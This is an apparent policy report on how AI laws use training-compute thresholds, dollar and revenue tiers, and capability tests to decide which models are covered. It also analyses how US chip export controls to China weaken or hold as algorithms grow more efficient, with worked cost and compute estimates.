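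Providers have two weeks to notify the European Commission once they reach the threshold or can reasonably foresee reaching it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). They can try to rebut the presumption with evidence such as benchmark results, but the duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

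Article 51 of the Act also lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps decide which models count as general-purpose, and providers of those models have lighter duties on documentation and copyright.

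AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws enacted in California (SB 53), New York (the amended RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional obligations, including publishing a safety framework. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) indicates that the state laws set no revenue floor for the basic category of frontier developer, although CSIS treats the revenue test as a condition for coverage.

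Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. A discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, used the 10²⁶ threshold but exempted developers with little revenue. Its successor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, keeps the threshold but applies its basic duties regardless of revenue. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill.

Two newer federal proposals rely less on compute. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with the revised FRONTIER Act and gives no compute threshold for any of the three. The SAFE AI Act's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*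 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), gives no threshold either, though it promises rules that adapt as the technology changes.

| Law or bill | Status | Compute line | Test for heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ FLOP (10²³ for lighter duties) | None, but the Commission can designate smaller models |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million a year |
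| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Pending | 10²⁶ | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending |

### More models cross the line

CSIS, using Epoch AI's data for May 2026, counts three models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Around fifteen more fall between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Both counts are probably too low, because the leading developers rarely publish their training compute. In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵, probably because it included less certain estimates.

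*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶ (90% intervals). It expects each year to add more models than the year before. Going from three models above 10²⁶ in May 2026 to 45, the low end of the forecast, at the end of 2028 would require the count to almost triple every year. The starting count is too low, which exaggerates the growth required, but fast growth is plausible. If everyone's training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer whose runs are 25 times smaller than the leader's will cross any fixed threshold two years after the leader.

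The cost of reaching each threshold shows who might cross it next. These figures assume H100 chips running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, priced at either October 2026 rental rates or the purchase price spread over four years of constant use.

| Training compute | H100-hours | Cost at transaction rent | Cost at advertised rent | Cost on owned chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 70,000 | $190,000 | $250,000 | $52,000 |
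| 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 million | $19 million | $25 million | $5 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 70 million | $190 million | $250 million | $52 million |

The last column covers only the chips, not servers, power or buildings. A developer that can train with 8-bit numbers would pay about half as much in every column, because the H100 performs twice as many operations per second in that format and the laws count every operation equally.

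If chips keep improving by 49% a year and rental prices fall accordingly, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP will cost about $2.6 million after five years. Rental prices rose in 2026, so the fall may come later, but a threshold at that level would eventually cover many ordinary start-ups.

In October 2026 David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, objected to a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill, which would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November he argued that leading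 models now use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

Most other critics of the draft thought it was too weak. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, they objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that the government would need to petition a federal court before it could block a model. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Neither these objections nor the promised rewrite addresses Sacks's point about the compute threshold.

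Sacks's estimate of the frontier is reasonable, since Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and the trend implies larger runs since. He is also right about the long-term direction. But "most of Silicon Valley" is far from true today, when a single run of 10²⁵ FLOP requires millions of dollars for chips. He also leaves out that a threshold a hundred times below the frontier can still cover models as capable as today's best once better methods reduce the compute they need. If those methods cut it threefold a year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP will match one of today's 10²⁷ FLOP runs in a little over four years, or in two years if they cut it tenfold.

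### More capability stays under it

If efficiency triples each year, a training run just below a fixed threshold can do after three years what once took 27 times as much compute. The table gives the same calculation for three rates of improvement, along with the date when a developer could match Grok 4, released in July 2025, while staying below each threshold.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Gain after three years | Grok 4's level possible below 10²⁶ FLOP | Grok 4's level possible below 10²⁵ FLOP |
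|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 4× | Late 2028 | Late 2033 |
| 3× | 27× | Late 2026 | Early 2029 |
| 10× | 1,000× | Spring 2026 | Spring 2027 |

These dates assume that Grok 4 used its compute efficiently, which it may not have, since GPT-5 performed about as well with around a fifth as much. That puts GPT-5 almost exactly at the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, and Epoch AI's estimates are too uncertain for an outsider to know whether it is above or below. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is below the EU's threshold too.

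Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the type of danger. Some dangers depend on an absolute level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. A model that reaches that level in 2029 is just as dangerous even if stronger models exist, so the threshold should fall as better methods reduce the compute needed to get there. Other dangers depend on a model being ahead of the rest. A model that finds software flaws is most dangerous before defenders have anything as good, which is a reason to raise the threshold as the frontier advances. Rules for catastrophic risk have to address both kinds of danger.

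Lawmakers have mostly prepared for raising compute thresholds. The FRONTIER Act's July text requires a Commerce Department official to review its thresholds at least every two years. The official must consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" when setting them, but can only increase them. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes the thresholds as adjustable as technology evolves, but this is true only of increases. If a dangerous ability became available at 10²⁵ FLOP, only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

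An earlier federal bill also set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. It would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would have taken effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In California, an earlier version of SB 53 let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to make them.

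The Commission can raise or lower the EU threshold, which makes the EU arrangement the most flexible of these. But developers cannot count on the threshold staying the same, and a company whose model falls just below it could suddenly face a long list of duties if the threshold drops.

### Drawing the line in dollars

Before SB 53, California tried a dollar threshold. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered some fine-tuned versions that cost more than $10 million. Developers would have calculated the cost from the average market price of cloud compute at the start of training. From 2027, a state agency would have set the operations threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold, which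 the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee presented as a safeguard for smaller developers.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that it could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because small, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act combined thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and the same $100 million, and also covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million. CSIS thinks legislators added the distillation rule because of DeepSeek-R1, and notes that another method for making small, powerful models would have escaped it. The final law drops the rule. A pending Michigan bill would instead cover models that cost more than $5 million if the developer has also spent more than $100 million on models in the past year, so spending on the experiments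 behind a cheap final run would partly count.

A threshold set in dollars corresponds to more FLOP as compute gets cheaper. At October's transaction price, $100 million bought about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If FLOP per dollar grew by 49% a year, the same sum would buy about seven times as much after five years, or 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training exceeded both 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million. At first, the FLOP threshold would have decided most cases. On that trend, from about the middle of 2028, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost less than $100 million and would not be covered.

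A dollar threshold partly solves the problem of rising numbers. It never covers developers just because chips have improved, so the duties stay on companies with large budgets, though it still covers more models as budgets grow. It is worse than a FLOP threshold at catching efficient models, because developers can use cheaper chips as well as better algorithms to increase effective compute without crossing it. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after five years a run just below a fixed FLOP threshold would have 243 times the effective compute of such a run at the start. For a fixed dollar threshold, the figure would be almost 1,800 times.

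Whether a run crosses a threshold set in dollars also depends on the rental market. The H100 rental indices that differ by more than a quarter would price a run of 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at $87 million or $112 million, on either side of a $100 million threshold. Ornn's index for Nvidia's B200 rose about 40% in the three months to early December, so a run on those chips that would have cost $75 million in September would have cost $105 million in December, for the same model. A developer could also stay below the threshold by waiting for rents to fall. Operations are a more stable unit than dollars, and a company can count them from its own records.

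### What the count leaves out

How well a compute threshold works depends on what it counts. The American laws and bills count the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes the developer makes. This covers most of the work of turning a base model into a reasoning model. Counting these later stages matters more each year because post-training has produced a growing share of capability gains.

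The rule is less clear when a company retrains another company's model. In the FRONTIER Act's July text, the compute count includes both the original run and any changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Read literally, this could make a start-up a frontier developer if it slightly retrains another company's model that was trained with 10²⁶ operations.

The European Commission's guidelines treat that case differently. A company that modifies a model becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original compute, the cutoff is instead a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. That much compute cost about $6.4 million at October's transaction price. The company's duties cover only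 its modification, unless the original has systemic risk, in which case the company must meet all the duties for such models.

The one-third rule lets companies retrain a model extensively without becoming its provider. Epoch AI estimated that the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1 took roughly a fifth as much compute as training its base model. A different company that downloaded the base model and did the same work would not have become the provider of the result, even though the training greatly changed the model's abilities. The limit also rises with the compute used to train the original model. A company could use 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 16 times the EU's main threshold, to retrain an open model of Grok 4's size and still stay below a third.

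Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is a larger gap. The guidelines don't count the compute used to train the stronger model, to generate publicly available synthetic data, or to train auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. A developer that distills a stronger model can therefore have a count that is accurate, legal and very low. Leaving out the stronger model's training is sensible, because a small company should not have to count a rival's training run, but it makes the count least informative for the models that catch up fastest.

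Thresholds based on training compute cannot cover the compute a model uses at inference. A model that works through a problem at length, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, can outperform a larger model that answers immediately, as Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B did. This extra compute is used after the model has been legally classified, and customers pay for much of it. The amount also varies by task, so a regulator could not simply add it to the training total.

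Covering inference compute would take a different kind of rule, such as one that requires developers to test models with as much compute per task as a determined user could afford. A test at ordinary settings could miss what the same model can do with more compute.

### Is compute the right test at all?

Two papers from 2024 lay out most of the arguments. In a paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as a first filter because more compute tends to bring more general ability, and so more potential for harm. Like Erben and colleagues, they point out that developers can estimate compute before a run and that rules based on it spare small companies. They argue that no other available measure has all of compute's advantages. But they think compute should only identify the models that need a closer look, and that regulators should use more direct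 evidence, such as capability tests, to decide what a developer must do about the risks.

*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the thresholds in use are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk, mainly because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Hooker then headed the research arm of Cohere, which builds smaller models than the leading developers. Small models often beat much larger ones from a year or so earlier, and developers can improve a model after training in ways that add little to its compute count. Hooker adds that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so any threshold set in advance is a guess. The paper recommends thresholds that move with the distribution of new models, and an index that combines compute with other signs of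 risk.

Both want other evidence alongside compute, so their remaining dispute is over how good a proxy compute is. Later data support each side in part. Mertens and colleagues found that scale explains most of the performance of the top models, which is about as much as a rough filter needs. But they also found a 41-fold spread in efficiency within single companies, which is wider than the tenfold gap between the EU and American thresholds. Compute is therefore a good guide to which developers might be at the frontier, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular model is.

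The argument over a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold also depends partly on which duties it triggers. A low threshold that required only a notification and a few standard tests would cost a start-up little and cover efficient models that a higher one misses. If the same threshold triggered outside audits and the risk of heavy penalties, Sacks's concern about small companies would be much more persuasive. The FRONTIER Act's July text separates these duties by company size.

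### Revenue tiers

The bill's spending test is the main improvement on earlier American rules. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argued that the Great American AI Act would let a rich company with no revenue train frontier models without any obligations. It called this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. Under the FRONTIER Act, every developer that crosses 10²⁶ must provide transparency and incident reports from the first day.

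A "large" developer, with at least $1 billion of AI development spending and more than $50 million of revenue over three years, must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. "Very large" developers, with $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue, need continuing assessments by a licensed outside organisation. The same analysis predicts that this top tier will cover about five companies. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Congressman Jay Obernolte's office argues that tying coverage to research spending spares smaller innovators unnecessary red tape.

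Company size has practical advantages over training-run size as a legal test. Spending and revenue appear in audited accounts, and a developer cannot avoid the test by splitting its training into stages. The spending definition also covers experiments and fine-tuning, which a count of one model's FLOP largely misses, and cheaper chips do not directly affect that definition.

Size tiers work less well against followers. Three years of research compute at the rates MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed would cost about $420 million and $650 million respectively, below the $1 billion threshold for a large developer. Staff, other development costs and recent growth may have pushed their totals above it. But Z.ai later released GLM-5.3, a model with advanced cyber skills, so a company near the bottom of the scale can still produce one. Size tiers also don't cover companies that stay below 10²⁶ FLOP, since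 they apply only to developers that have crossed that line.

### Lines that follow the frontier

The threshold could instead move with the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A small regulator could handle that many.

The drawback is that increasingly capable models keep falling outside the rules. The next table compares four kinds of threshold, all starting at 10²⁶ FLOP and $190 million. It assumes that each year the largest training run grows fivefold, FLOP per dollar grows 1.49-fold and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold.

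| Kind of line | Position after three years | Rent for a run of that size | Effective compute just below it, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | $58 million | 27× |
| Fixed in dollars | 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $190 million | 89× |
| Follows the largest run | 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | $7 billion | 3,400× |
| Lowered to hold capability constant | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $2 million | 1× |

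The last two rows show why no single threshold can both follow the frontier and hold capability constant. A threshold that follows the frontier covers the companies that reach new abilities first, but after three years it would exempt models far more capable than today's best. One that holds capability constant would by then apply to anyone with $2 million for chips, including some university groups. A fixed threshold is a compromise between the two, but both problems grow unless somebody updates it.

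A threshold that follows the frontier also requires regulators to know how much compute the largest training runs use. Outside estimates for a single model can be wrong by a factor of three or more, so a public threshold would depend on confidential reports from a few companies. One company's unusually large run would also raise the threshold for everyone, exempting models that were previously covered even though they had not changed.

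### Capability tests and designation

Testing a model directly avoids most of these problems, since a model that can build a working cyberattack is dangerous however little compute it took to train. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in this direction. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation impose limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models. Compute is one of those inputs, so the bill could bring back a compute limit without setting a number in the statute. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

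Tests have two drawbacks that compute thresholds avoid. A developer can estimate a model's compute months before the model exists, while a test needs a finished or half-finished model, which somebody could already steal or misuse. Tests also cost too much to run on every model, so a regulator has to choose which ones to examine. A compute threshold is one way to choose, but a regulator who relies on it will not test efficient small models that fall below it.

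The European Commission can designate such a model. It can consider the size and quality of the model's training data, its benchmark results, its ability to process different kinds of input and its number of users, as well as its compute. A provider can ask for a new assessment six months after designation and, if that request fails, again six months later.

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 included a weaker version of the EU's procedure. The attorney general would have reported to the legislature on small or trailing developers that might create catastrophic risks, but bringing them under the law would have required new legislation. CSIS calls this approach slower but more democratic. The US government has already targeted specific models by name without using a compute threshold. In June 2026, it used an export control directive to block people who were not American citizens from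 accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

Designation works only after someone has noticed that a model is dangerous. For an open-weight model that may be too late, because designation puts duties on the original provider but doesn't affect copies already downloaded. The Commission would have to act before release, but a developer that stays below 10²⁵ FLOP has no duty to tell it about an upcoming model.

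## Do chip export controls weaken as models need less compute?

Chip export controls become less effective over time at keeping a given capability out of a country, because the compute needed for it keeps falling. They remain more effective at keeping the country behind the leaders, because better algorithms help both sides and a fixed limit puts the restricted side at a growing disadvantage as chips improve. How long a delay this disadvantage causes depends on how fast AI progresses. Most of the evidence comes from US restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China, which began in 2022.

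### What China could buy in December 2026

The most powerful Nvidia chip that the US let Chinese companies buy was the H200, and only under licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, used to refuse such licences by default. Since 15 January 2026 it has judged applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Exporters must certify that enough supply remains for American buyers, have the chips tested in the US, and guard against misuse by remote users. The US also charges a 25% tariff on the chips when they pass through the country on their way to China.

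Few chips have reached China this way. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that a senior Commerce official told Congress in July that H200 exports had been "minimal". Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the three months to 25 October, or around 90,000 chips at $26,000 each. In mid-November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

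Nvidia did not explain why it had stopped, but the Chinese government has obstructed sales at least as much as the American one. The US approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US allows each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China. The Chinese government wants to reduce its dependence on US technology and has withheld approval for large imports.

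By November several big internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so that stock equals about a third of the computing capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, since that many chips at $26,000 each would cost nearly $16 billion.

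In October 2026 China's government also proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters.

### Rented chips and the Megaspeed case

A Chinese company can train a model on chips outside China, either by buying them for a data centre elsewhere or by renting time on somebody else's. The US closed the first route in late 2023 by requiring a licence for sales of controlled chips to any company with its headquarters in China, wherever the chips go. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes this as a measure against circumvention. In guidance published in May, BIS (2026) repeated that the rule covers companies whose ultimate parent is in China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that some exporters could have thought otherwise because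 BIS had stopped enforcing a different set of chip rules in 2025.

Chinese companies could rent large blocks of powerful chips abroad without a licence until November 2026. The interim rule that BIS announced on 16 November treats remote access to such chips as an export, so these rentals now need a licence. Data centres must check who owns and controls their customers (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule also requires new licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

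Renting had probably become a large business. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers delayed or cancelled after the rule. That is enough to rent about half a million H100s for a year at October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour each, although some of the demand may not have come from Chinese customers.

The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. In three years it went from an inactive Chinese gaming subsidiary to one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026). Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and some of those chips may have gone to China. That sum would buy about 460,000 H100s at their 2025 price.

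American officials were slow to act on their suspicions about Megaspeed. Their inquiry began after suspicious activity in 2024 (News Made Clear, *US says Megaspeed chip inquiry began after suspicious activity in 2024*, 2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and by November 2026 the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that a newly unsealed indictment accuses a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China on Megaspeed's behalf. These are allegations, and House Democrats are still seeking records on how officials handled the inquiry (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed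 Case*, 2026).

About two years therefore passed between the first suspicions and a public charge. Better algorithms make such delays more damaging because they let chips that have already arrived do more useful training. If efficiency triples each year, a chip diverted in late 2024 can do nine times as much useful training by late 2026.

Chips have also leaked through channels other than Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December that smugglers take computers with Nvidia chips into China. Chinese universities on an American blacklist obtained Nvidia chips, according to procurement records described in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026). By late November the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026).

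SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, powering about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At the same ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.3 million, more than Epoch AI's minimum estimate for Anthropic at that date. The chips in China may be older, and they are spread across many owners, so no single Chinese company could use them all for one model.

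### What Congress proposes

Congress is close to writing stricter limits into law. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which was the last approval they needed to be included. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the bills.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and cover remote access. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, chiefly those from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their rules. Negotiators softened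 its servicing provisions, so companies would need American permission to service restricted tools in China instead of facing an outright ban.

These measures have a much better chance of passing than most AI legislation because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. They could still fail. Congress left a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, out of the previous year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

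### How officials measure a chip

The controls need a way to decide which chips count as advanced. The main one is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × bits per number

Total processing performance (TPP) is the same count of bit-operations that Epoch AI uses to compare prices, expressed in trillions. Because it multiplies operations by the number of bits, a manufacturer can't make a chip look slower or faster by choosing a different number format. The limits the US adopted in October 2023 require a licence to export a chip to China if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is around 15,800.

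Regulators also look at performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. Without this test, a manufacturer could stay below the TPP limit by selling a smaller version of a restricted chip, and buyers could combine several.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit within these limits. Its TPP is about 2,400, or 15% of the H100's. The US halted H20 exports in April 2025 but allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Sales did not recover. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent $4.4 billion on H20s in early 2025 and $0.2 billion in the third quarter.

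### Why a fixed limit costs buyers more each year

In early 2024, a dollar spent on H20s bought about a third of the performance it would have bought in H100s. By the third quarter of 2025, it bought about a seventh of what it would have bought in GB300s, Nvidia's newest chips. The gap widened because buyers elsewhere had moved to better chips while the H20's performance per dollar stayed the same.

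| Quarter | H20 | Best widely sold Nvidia chip | Disadvantage of the H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 (Q1) | 0.31 | 0.89 (H100/H200) | 2.9× |
| Late 2024 (Q4) | 0.32 | 1.72 (GB200) | 5.4× |
| Mid-2025 (Q2) | 0.32 | 2.30 (GB300) | 7.2× |
| Autumn 2025 (Q3) | 0.32 | 2.32 (GB300) | 7.3× |

The middle columns show performance per dollar, with an H100 at its 2025 price equal to 1.

From early 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, Chinese buyers spent about $18.5 billion on H20s. By these figures, those chips together had the peak speed of roughly 220,000 H100s. Without the limit, the same money would have bought about 660,000 H100s at the prices of the time.

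Letting China buy H200s removes much of this disadvantage. In the third quarter of 2025, the GB300 had 2.3 times the H200's performance per dollar, or about 2.9 times if the buyer pays the full 25% tariff. The easing in January therefore put Chinese buyers roughly back where they were in early 2024. If the H200 remains the best chip they can buy and new chips keep improving by 49% a year, the disadvantage will grow from 2.9-fold to almost tenfold in three years.

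The ratios have the same weaknesses as Epoch AI's other price-performance figures, and Epoch AI warns that prices are especially uncertain in restricted markets. Smuggled chips may cost much more than the official price, and the figures exclude chips that a buyer cannot get at any price.

Peak speed is also a poor guide to the cost of running a model, because TPP leaves out memory. The H20 has faster memory than the H100 and costs a little less than half as much. During inference, the time spent reading parameters from memory often matters more than the time spent on arithmetic, so a company that mainly served existing models may have lost little by buying H20s. The H20's sevenfold disadvantage applies to training, and its disadvantage for inference was probably much smaller.

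### What 10,000 chips can do

Better algorithms weaken chip export controls by reducing the compute needed to match an existing model. Some Chinese companies have 10,000 H200s in the mainland. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips perform about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP a day, so training a model with Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take four years. By December 2026, 17 months after Grok 4's release, a latecomer would need less compute than that to match it.

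| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Compute needed to match Grok 4 | Time on 10,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 years |
| 1.6× | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 years |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10 months |
| 10× | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8 weeks |

On these assumptions, a limit of 10,000 chips could have kept a company from matching Grok 4 in 2025 but would hardly delay it in 2027. The faster rates are more relevant because the company can copy published methods and learn from stronger models. If the US wants to deny China one specific dangerous capability, controls can only delay China from getting it.

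Better algorithms do not necessarily help a company with fewer chips catch up with the leaders. An American company with 1.5 million H100-equivalents can use the same algorithms, and multiplying both sides' effective compute by the same factor leaves their ratio unchanged. Some algorithms also help more in larger training runs, which favours the leader.

### Turning a compute gap into months

The leader's advantage in time is the period in which its own effective compute grew by as much as the gap:

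lead in months = 12 × ln(gap) / ln(yearly growth of effective compute)

Estimates of algorithmic progress of 1.6-fold, 3-fold and 10-fold a year give growth of 8-fold, 15-fold and 50-fold a year. At those rates, a tenfold gap amounts to about 13, 10 or 7 months of growth.

| Gap in compute | Example | 8× growth | 15× growth | 50× growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9× | GB300 against an H200 with tariff, per dollar | 6 months | 5 months | 3 months |
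| 7.3× | GB300 against an H20, per dollar | 11 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 10× | A leader with ten times a follower's compute | 13 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 14× | Colossus 2 against Huawei's Horinger data centre | 15 months | 12 months | 8 months |

The formula assumes that effective compute grows equally fast on both sides. If the restricted side's chips do not improve while the leader's improve 49% a year, the gap widens and the lead grows by one to two months each year. Faster growth in effective compute can offset this. If growth jumps from 15-fold to 50-fold a year, the lead from a tenfold gap shrinks by three months. Under a fixed chip limit, the widening gap would take more than two years to add those months back.

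A shorter lead may still matter as much as a longer one did. Seven months at 50-fold annual growth covers the same tenfold difference in effective compute as 13 months at 8-fold growth, so the leader's models are just as far ahead. But the government has less time to use the lead, and safety testing, new laws and repairs to vulnerable software don't speed up just because AI does. Faster progress therefore weakens the controls if the US wants them to provide time to prepare, but not if it wants a military or commercial advantage.

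### How much compute China has

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, its capacity is about 105,000 H100-equivalents, or about 7% that of SpaceX's Colossus 2. If Ascend chips reached 40% of their peak speed in a large training run, Horinger could match Grok 4's training compute in about four and a half months. That would let China train a model of that size on its own chips about a year and a half after an American company did.

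The gap in spending is similar. MiniMax and Z.ai, two of the best Chinese developers, together spent about $360 million on research compute in a year, a fourteenth of what OpenAI spent in 2024. All of Z.ai's research compute spending would have paid for less than half of Grok 4's final training run. Part of the difference is due to American companies' revenue. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $105 billion a year at their current rate.

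Companies like these two may be limited more by money than by chips, and lifting the controls would not by itself give them a budget as large as their American rivals'. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large profitable businesses but cannot get as many advanced chips as they want. The controls therefore probably hold them back more than they do the start-ups, even though the start-ups' models attract much of the attention.

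The gap between Chinese and American AI is smaller in models than in hardware. Open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, were about three to seven months behind closed American ones in 2026. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that lag implies a two- to fivefold gap in effective compute, much smaller than the 14-fold gap in data centres and research spending. Distillation and the leaders' slow releases may explain part of the difference between the two gaps.

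Smuggled and rented chips are another explanation, since neither appears in a comparison of official data centres. If they matter a lot, the November rule should lengthen the lag during 2027, after the licence deadline passes. If the lag stays at three to seven months, copying and distillation are the better explanation. Rising imports of H200s or a change in American release schedules could make the result harder to interpret.

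### What DeepSeek did and did not show

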